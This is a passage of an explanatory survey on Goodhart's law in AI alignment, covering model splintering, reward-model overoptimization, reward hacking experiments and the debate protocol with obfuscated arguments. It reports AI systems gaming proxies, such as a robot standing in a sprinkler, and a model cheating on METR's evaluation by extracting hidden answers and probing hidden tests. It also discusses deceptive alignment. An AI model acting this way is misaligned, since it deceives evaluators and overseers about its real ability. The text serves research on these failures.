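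"Undefined", "uncertain" and "contentious" are separate conditions. If V is uncertain, it has a value that nobody knows. If V is contentious, different people may each have a definite V but disagree about whose should count. The proxy has nothing to match only if V is undefined. Below, a situation is *settled* if "good" has a determinate meaning there, whether or not anyone has worked out the answer.

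A goal stated in terms of one imperfect model of the world can lose its determinate meaning when people, or an AI system, move to another imperfect model in which those terms no longer pick out one thing. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*. A summary of his work gives the example of gases. If all gases are treated as ideal, a sample can be described by its pressure, volume and temperature. In a finer theory that distinguishes between gases, "a liter of gas at standard temperature and pressure" covers a liter of nitrogen, a liter of oxygen and many other things. Goals can splinter in the same way. A rule that rewarded "honor" might once have been clear enough, but the concept has since split into several narrower ones, and the rule doesn't determine how much to reward each.

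Armstrong recommends studying these transitions directly instead of trying to approximate a perfect model. In his view, people have a partial list of moral rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them, but no complete moral system that a programmer could implement. An AI system may need only a few reasonable extensions. For example, an industrial robot that sorts two kinds of object doesn't need a theory of borderline cases if someone removes them first.

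A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that he had conflated splintering with an ordinary change of distribution. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so relies on color. A picture of a white cat is outside its training distribution, and it gives the wrong answer. But its set of concepts hasn't changed, and the case is still settled because nobody doubts that the animal is a cat. A familiar case can also be unsettled. Most people want to save lives and also don't want to kill, and these wishes conflict in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which saving several people means killing one.

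Armstrong replied by asking why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one problem might help with the other. The distinction affects what to do next, as his own post partly recognizes. Asking people for more feedback will help if they have a definite preference that they haven't expressed in enough detail, but if the preference itself is underdefined, more feedback of the same kind won't resolve it, and someone needs a way to decide the open question.

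The commenter's account is too narrow to describe Goodharting in general, because many standard examples involve outcomes whose value is already settled. Everyone in the nail-factory story would agree that one-gram nails are useless, and the strange plans are worth −1,000 by stipulation. The account applies best to very capable systems, which could bring about situations that people have never had to evaluate.

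### Whether there is a true utility to miss

Charlie Steiner goes further in a series of posts on reducing Goodhart's law, which concludes with *Goodhart: Endgame*. He denies that people have a single true utility function, even in ordinary life. Humans are physical systems, and inferring preferences from a physical system requires choosing which parts of it to count as the person, how to treat contradictory behavior, and how to extend a preference to new circumstances. Steiner holds that even knowing the exact state of someone's brain would allow different inferences about what that person wants, and that several of them could be acceptable.

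He accepts that a true utility is a convenient assumption in easy cases. For example, a trainer rewards dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, and they learn to tear the trash into smaller pieces. The trainer has only mispredicted what the reward would produce. For harder cases, he replaces "the proxy diverges from V" with "one reasonable model of human preferences diverges from the others". The valid region is then the set of situations where the reasonable models roughly agree.

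In an example from earlier in the series, someone builds ten models of their own taste in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If one of the models is correct and each is equally likely to be, the expected rating is 101.8, and the person should choose this meal over one that all ten models rate at 8. The strange meal has the higher expected rating as long as the tenth model has more than about a 0.6% chance of being right. Steiner would rather give more weight to the pessimistic models, and he thinks this is legitimate because the models aren't competing guesses at a hidden fact. A realist, who believes there is such a fact, can also refuse the meal, but has to argue that a rating of 1,000 on a ten-point scale is evidence of a broken model.

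Steiner's view raises a difficulty for the idea of a proxy's error, because U − V is undefined wherever V is. The 2ε bound, the average overestimate and the correlation therefore apply only to situations where V is defined. Leaving out the other situations makes the proxy look better than it is. If V were undefined for the ten strange plans, dropping them would give an average overestimate of zero and a correlation of 1.

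A realist would answer that V does have a value in those situations and people just don't know it. One commenter argued that if there were no fact about what people want overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI system is aligned with them, and hence no alignment problem. On this view, behavior may be too little evidence to determine someone's values, but human evolution and the workings of the brain provide more. Another reader of the series similarly objected that Steiner's list of choices shows that values are hard to infer, not that there are none to infer. Steiner's claim about brain states is meant to answer this objection, but it is a philosophical claim that a committed realist will deny.

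Much of the mathematics doesn't require either position. Neth points out that his argument doesn't need a unique utility function, only a family of functions that are transformations of one another. This removes the worry about units but not Steiner's worry, because all the functions in such a family rank states in the same order, while Steiner's models can disagree about which of two states is better.

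A wider family can handle that disagreement. Suppose the acceptable versions of V rate a strange plan anywhere from −1,000 to −200. The proxy's score of 120 is then definitely an overestimate, by at least 320, even though the exact size of the error is indeterminate. If the acceptable versions run from −1,000 to 1,240, the plan's value under Armstrong's mirror-image utility, there is no fact about whether the proxy overrates or underrates the plan. A planner might still have good reason to avoid the plan. Steiner thinks people already have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how to interpret and apply their preferences, and that one of these is against pushing the world to where the notion of human preferences breaks down.

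A reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* replied that sometimes every option is out of distribution because the future differs from the past, especially if AI systems are inventing new technologies. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a system to stay where preferences are settled today. Such a rule would need a way to extend the settled region, as Armstrong's approach also does.

### The "goodhart boundary"

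Some alignment researchers call the border of the valid region the "goodhart boundary". A commenter in another online discussion suggested that it might be a robustness threshold, the point up to which a trained model extrapolates its trained behavior correctly. This applies the idea to everything a model does, not only to its goal. The algorithm that people take a model to be following is a simplified description of its behavior, which may be accurate for some inputs and badly wrong for others. For example, "recognizes cats" accurately describes how the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs handles animals like those, but not how it handles a white cat.

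A robustness threshold needn't be where the data ends. In the fertilizer example, the farmer's rule that x units add x to the harvest overstates the gain by x²/100, and nobody has tested it beyond 5 units. If an error of 10% of the predicted gain is acceptable, the rule is good enough up to x = 10. More fertilizer keeps helping until x = 50, well after the rule has become inaccurate. If the base policy is to choose an amount between 0 and 5 at random, reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense begins only at about 97.5, where the harvest falls below what the base policy achieves. "The border" could reasonably mean any of these four points, and the farmer has direct evidence only about the first, the 5-unit limit of testing.

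The harvest at least declines gradually. The commenter's threshold is also meant to exclude any risk of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as intended in training but changes its behavior suddenly and systematically somewhere outside the training distribution. Performance just inside the border might then be no guide to behavior beyond it.

Looking for disagreement among models, as Steiner proposes, is one way to locate a border without knowing V, but models can agree and still be wrong. Ten models fitted to the same ordinary plans could all give the strange plans a score of 120. The commenter who raised the cat example said similarly that uncertainty measures in machine learning catch many kinds of failure but can't be expected to detect every bad situation in advance.

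## How optimization carries a system out of the valid region

In the thousand-plan example, a planner who picks at random gets a strange plan once in a hundred tries, which is rare enough for the proxy to look reliable. Optimization makes strange plans common, even if nobody is looking for them. This can happen when a planner chooses among many samples, or when a system acts repeatedly and each action changes the situations it faces later.

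### Choosing the best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For example, a language model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks one. OpenAI calls this perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy. In WebGPT, its project on answering questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning.

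Suppose the planner draws n of the thousand plans, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest U. If all n are ordinary, the best of them has an average V of 100n/(n + 1). If at least one is strange, the planner chooses it, because its score of 120 beats every ordinary plan. The chance of drawing at least one strange plan is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so

E[V] = 0.99ⁿ × 100n/(n + 1) − 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

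| n | Chance of a strange plan | log n − (n − 1)/n | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.19 | 67.7 | 45.4 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.64 | 81.6 | 37.4 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.84 | 98.0 | −68.4 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 3.17 | 108.7 | −422.6 |

Average U rises with every row of the table, but average V peaks at n = 2. A second draw raises the average of the best ordinary plan from 50 to 66.7, while a third adds only 8.3. Each draw also adds about one percentage point to the chance of a strange plan, which lowers average V by roughly 11 points. The gain from another draw keeps shrinking, while this loss at first stays about the same, so the planner should stop early, but it can't tell this from the proxy scores of ordinary plans.

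The middle column shows how far selection has moved the results from the base distribution, measured by KL divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio, in units called *nats*. A planner who picked at random from the top 1% of plans would make each of those plans 100 times as likely as before, so the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The formula for best-of-n follows from the ranks of the options. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than the chosen option. The best of n draws falls below a given level t with probability tⁿ, so the density ratio at u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u for the chosen option is −1/n, and therefore

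KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the thousand-plan example, the true divergence can't exceed 4.6 nats because the strange plans make up 1% of the base distribution, yet the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include repeats, which is often true of long written answers.

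KL divergence doesn't measure whether the movement did any harm. If the ten strange plans were unexpectedly good, only the average V in the table would be different.

### When actions change later situations

Best-of-n can't make any option more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because the planner can only choose among the n options it draws. A policy that acts repeatedly can shift the distribution of states much further through small changes to its actions.

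In an invented example, a controller gives a diabetic patient either a normal dose of insulin or a slightly low one, 20 times in a row, and the patient's blood sugar becomes dangerous only if all 20 doses are low. A base policy that chooses at random reaches this dangerous state about once in a million courses of treatment. A new policy that gives the low dose 90% of the time reaches it in 12% of them. The new policy makes a low dose only 1.8 times as likely at each step, but it makes the dangerous state about 127,000 times as likely. Matching that 12% rate with the base policy would require drawing about 136,000 whole courses of treatment each time and keeping the cheapest, which is the one that uses the least insulin.

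Suppose the proxy rewards cheap treatment. Under the base policy, the patient's blood sugar is nearly always healthy and an occasional low dose saves money without doing harm, so the proxy passes its checks. Under the new policy, the patient badly needs insulin, but the unchanged proxy still gives the low dose a higher score.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin over health. The optimized policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy in a given state, so comparing the two action by action would have made the change look minor. But typical blood sugar levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

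A system can also change the population that supplies its data, which machine-learning researchers call *performativity*. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the standard example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what users do, so that the next round of training starts from different behavior. They expect the effect to grow as AI systems become more influential, but they leave it out of their main argument because they consider the theory too undeveloped.

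### Reward models with a "gold" standard

Measuring how far one can safely optimize a reward model requires many judgments of V. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by which answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies.

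They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or n ≈ 1,400. Halving β would double the gain at the peak and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 37% of the distance at which the gain returns to zero. The researchers doubt that this second formula holds close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

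Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it on new data up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, mainly because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covered only two sizes.

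KL divergence was a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to achieve the same improvement or do the same damage. A policy can diverge in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked much more similar.

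They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the noise had been independent and followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising. Because it fell, either the noise was of another kind or the optimized answers had moved outside the range on which the reward model was trained. They favor the second explanation and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and they had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This is a sensible reading of the curves, but the experiment didn't separately test where the reward model stopped being accurate.

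### The geometry of a reversal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how optimizing a proxy can first help and then harm, as in the earlier example of x and y drawing on a common pool. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest. The achievable frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

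Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let x and y be the frequencies of two activities, in arbitrary units, with x + y at most 10 and neither below zero. The proxy is U = 2x + y and the true utility is V = x + 2y. Their directions of steepest increase are only 37° apart. Starting from (2, 2), the optimizer moves in the proxy's direction to (6, 4), and V rises from 6 to 14. At that point x + y has reached its limit, so the optimizer can raise U further only by increasing x and reducing y. It continues to (10, 0), where U is at its maximum of 20 and V has dropped to 10.

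A slightly different proxy, 0.9x + y, would have led the optimizer to (0, 10) instead, where V reaches its maximum of 20. A small change in the proxy can therefore switch the final policy from one corner to another. Reversals become less likely as the angle between the proxy and the true reward shrinks. They become more likely as optimization continues, because the optimizer meets further sides at less favorable angles.

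Karwowski and colleagues looked for such reversals in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and they call Goodharting "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often Goodharting occurs with the proxies that designers actually choose. It also includes any fall from the peak, so the slide from 14 to 10 would count even though V ends above its starting value of 6. By contrast, reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it requires a result worse than the base policy.

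The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. The designer should stop optimizing once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, that threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the way to (6, 4) and only 0.71 along the side, so the rule stops the optimizer at (6, 4), where V peaks.

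In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every reversal but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. If V had been identical to U, stopping at (6, 4) would have needlessly forgone a rise from 16 to 20. If the designer's bound on the angle is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that it will prevent a reversal.

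### More realistic tasks and newer models

Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a proxy without restraint in five settings. They took or closely adapted four of the proxies from earlier research on reward hacking, so the results show how bad the outcome can be but not how often it happens. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | What the proxy rewards | Base policy | After optimizing the proxy | After optimizing the true reward |
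|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | outcomes, ignoring some political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | low spending on insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | score from a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | tomatoes that appear watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

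In the last setting, a simulated robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered to it. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after optimization. The language model ended far below the base policy on true reward, which strong selection can't cause when errors are independent of V. If reinforcement learning behaves at all like selection, the reward model's errors must have been larger on bad answers.

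The rise and fall also appears without a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to satisfy written lists of criteria, such as whether an answer is well organized. GPT-4o mini checked the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of questions. On difficult medical questions, the largest Qwen model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o mini kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% by step 600.

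A grader that is always too strict or too lenient would shift its whole curve up or down, but it wouldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger grader whose errors changed as the model changed could produce the same pattern. But they found that the trained model's answers became more uniform and template-like, which supports their interpretation.

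*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy, measured against labeled answers, fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33% by step 45 of 476. But the correlation between proxy reward and accuracy stayed near zero throughout training, so the proxy seems to have been poor almost from the start, rather than a good one that failed under optimization.

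Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. Direct preference optimization trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it and related methods degrade similarly at high KL divergence.

How much optimization a reward model can bear depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. They predicted that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

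√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data can't support any further gain. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score followed √log M closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about equally well. The formula implies very slow returns, since multiplying the data by 500 in this way raises √log M by only 40%.

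The theory behind the formula assumes that rewards follow a bell curve and are independent across answers. The theory sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't by itself predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues measured the effect only through best-of-n and a closely related reweighting of sampled answers. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

Developers can also collect fresh judgments on the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model, which extends the region where the proxy is valid. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final gold score, so each additional round adds less than the one before. The same survey reports diminishing gains from retraining in practice. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with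 Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy that learned only an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the model overoptimized it again within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

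A June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, shows this problem in a case where nobody has a gold score. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR wants to know whether the model can do the work, and its proxy is whether the model's submission passes a task's automatic scoring.

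METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

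The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the estimate. Passing a test was good evidence of ability when models mostly either solved a task or failed it, but it is much weaker evidence when a model often passes without solving the task.

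METR relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and results that OpenAI shared, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Unlike the experiments with gold models, the evaluation therefore doesn't isolate optimization pressure as the cause of the cheating.

### Stand-ins for V, and proxies that survive

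Most of these experiments replace V with something researchers can compute, such as a gold reward model, which is itself only a proxy for V. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model on the "true" reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit that too. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. People may, for instance, choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Real overoptimization could therefore begin earlier than the gold curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

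Not every imperfect proxy causes the true reward to fall. For example, a proxy that overestimates every option by the same amount leads to the same choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues which found that, depending on the conditions, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, about four in five cases had no reversal, even at the highest optimization pressure they tried.

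Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The experiments partly support the premise. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve well beyond the data they had fitted, but they needed gold scores to fit it. The stopping rule for reinforcement learning needs no gold scores during training, but it needs a trustworthy bound on how far the proxy's direction is from the true one. A developer with neither gold scores nor such a bound can monitor only the proxy score, which usually kept rising in the failures described here.

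## Debate and the judge's ruling as a proxy

Debate is meant to make the proxy harder to exploit. A person rating an AI system's answer without help may miss its flaws. In debate, a second system earns its reward by pointing them out, so a bad answer should be less likely to score well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

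### How a debate works

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system won. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each system more likely to win. The judge's instructions might simply be to reward the system that said the most useful true thing. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

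Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Each reply attacks the previous claim, and neither debater lists every consideration about beaches, prices and weather. A debater who abandons a claim should lose, as Alice should if she switches to Hawaii.

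The proposal depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, two evenly matched systems should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because the opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this hope as a claim to test in each setting.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge is a fast computer program. Alone, it can solve only easy problems. Given a proposed solution, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as large Sudoku puzzles. Each further turn of debate appears to let it judge harder problems. With enough turns, it can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

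For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). Alice states the total and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after 20 splits, only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. In total, the judge does some subtraction and one primality check instead of about a million.

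This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

### Why debate can goodhart

The commenter's claim that debate can goodhart like other systems rests on four premises:

1. Training rewards the judge's ruling. The ruling is therefore the proxy U, and the quality of the answer is the true utility V.
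2. Judges mostly rule correctly on the kinds of argument that people ordinarily make, which is the reason for trusting them.
3. Training makes the debaters more likely to use whatever arguments win.
4. The arguments that win most reliably can be unlike ordinary ones, and some of them can win for bad answers.

The first premise is true by design. In practice, human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict most of the rulings, which may put the proxy one step further from the truth. The second premise is an empirical claim about people, and the third describes what training does.

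The fourth premise is that some bad answers survive debate and that training can find them. This is the disputed premise, because it has to take the opponent into account. When a person rates answers alone, a bad answer only has to look good, but in debate it also has to survive the best available reply. Debate removes every bad answer that meets four conditions: the answer has a flaw that can be explained to a human, the opponent can find the flaw, the opponent is motivated to mention it, and the judge accepts the explanation.

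The 2ε bound and the density ratio apply to debate even though debate has no explicit utility function over states of the world. They require only a set of options, a score for each option and, for the density ratio, a base distribution. In debate, an option is an answer together with the arguments for and against it, the score is the judge's ruling, and the base distribution could be the debates that people hold without any training. The debaters don't need to represent a utility function internally, since training selects for winning whether they do or not. The ruling is a proxy because the judge sees only the transcript, while the value of the answer depends on what happens when someone acts on it.

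### Kosoy's definition and her reply

Kosoy accepts that debate could fail in this way. She defines Goodharting in debate as producing a bad answer that a debater can still defend successfully in front of the judge, even against an opponent who points out all its flaws. She assumes that such an answer is harder to produce than one that is both good and defensible.

Suppose that one candidate answer in a thousand is good and defensible, and one in a million is bad but defensible. A system that picks at random from the defensible answers will give a bad one only about once in a thousand times. Suppose also that good answers win 95% of their debates, because judges sometimes get confused, while the rare bad ones win 99%. A system that maximizes its chance of winning will give a bad answer whenever it can find one. Kosoy's assumption therefore supports moderate but not unlimited selection. This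 matches her claim that some range of settings for quantilized debate will yield good answers.

Kosoy's main example is the question "What is a good plan to solve AI risk?" People who work on this question don't worry about accidentally writing a bad plan that withstands every objection, and it is hard to imagine them writing one even on purpose. She adds that debate isn't very different from what people already do, since they search for plans largely by evaluating arguments and looking for counterarguments. She considers the argument especially strong if the base distribution consists of human debaters, though an AI system may not be able to predict such rich human behavior reliably.

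*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* examines a related assumption, which Stuart Armstrong calls "no indescribable hellworlds": if an outcome is terrible by someone's own values, there is some way to explain to that person why. This makes some sense, because it is unclear how an outcome could violate people's values if no explanation could convince them that it did. But a system trained to produce such explanations may also learn to argue persuasively against good options. The post therefore also assumes that every bad argument has an explainable flaw, including bad arguments against other arguments.

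Even then, honesty might not win. If every argument, good or bad, also has a fake rebuttal that the judge finds convincing, honest and dishonest debaters are equally open to attack. For honesty to win, true refutations have to be easier to find, or more convincing, than fake ones.

### Which questions fit the assumption

Kosoy's assumption is most plausible for calculations and formal proofs. If a total is wrong, some part of it must be wrong, as in the example of the primes, and an opponent who can do the calculation can find that part. In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics. They chose to study physics puzzles instead because the reasoning those require is less formal.

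The assumption also seems plausible for facts that a debater can reveal. In a game that Irving and colleagues tried informally, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the picture. A debater who calls a cat's eye a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green above or below it. Each lie requires more lies, and eventually the opponent can expose one by revealing a pixel. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth keeps this advantage when statements are not easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuading and deceiving.

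Plans for AI risk are a harder case than Kosoy suggests. Her argument concerns how often people come across deceptive plans, which is a fact about the base distribution. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens after optimization. They argue that alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. They warn that even if the AI systems doing the research don't intend to deceive anyone, optimization pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

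This can happen without any increase in subtle mistakes. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the system is much better, but the reviewers catch none of the 10 that remain, so their earlier 90% catch rate no longer shows how reliable they are.

A bad plan may therefore survive a debate because neither debater notices the problem. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters so that neither can overpower the other. But two copies of a model are likely to miss the same problems, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared training to make AI systems' errors more correlated than those of human researchers. Kosoy may still be right that good plans are easier to find than bad ones that survive debate, but the difficulty of deliberate deception isn't sufficient evidence for this, because a bad plan can survive without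 any intent to deceive.

Debate also has difficulty with questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence, because it follows one line of argument while the answer may depend on how everything fits together. If ten studies support a conclusion but all use the same data, an opponent who examines any one study may find nothing wrong, because the mistake is counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence. A debater can summarize the evidence and let the opponent challenge the summary. Irving and colleagues said this works when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they were unsure whether it gives the right result in general. The 2026 paper on automated alignment concludes that existing protocols have no good solution for correlated evidence.

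### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters in free-form debates could often evade challenges by ignoring questions, steering attention away from weak points and reinterpreting ambiguous statements. In response, the team limited each round to one disputed part of the previous round. It also added *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so a debater who keeps changing the meaning of a term is likely to give inconsistent answers.

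These changes helped, but they exposed another problem. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build a large argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has found them. The honest debater says that the number has factors and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. One of these claims must be false, but knowing which one would reveal information about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range and the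 honest debater can reliably pick the false part each time, the honest debater can factor the number, which nobody is known to be able to do.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because the judge could learn that proofs about the test are much easier to check than claims about factors. The physics puzzles troubled them more, because there they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones. To construct one, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a wrong answer rests on several false claims, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

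Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and an honest argument on another question has 1,000 true steps. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error in the obfuscated argument. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 steps, so the debate saves almost no work. The dishonest debater can also attack the honest argument by claiming it contains an error somewhere. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it probably has a flaw that nobody can locate.

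With ordinary arguments, an able opponent's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there isn't one. Debate rewards a debater when the opponent finds no flaw, so training favors arguments whose flaws are hard to find. This can move arguments outside the region where the judge's ruling is a valid proxy. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier theory was too optimistic because it assumed debaters with unlimited computation. With realistic limits, they think a judge can essentially trust only conclusions whose full justification the debaters could have written out and checked.

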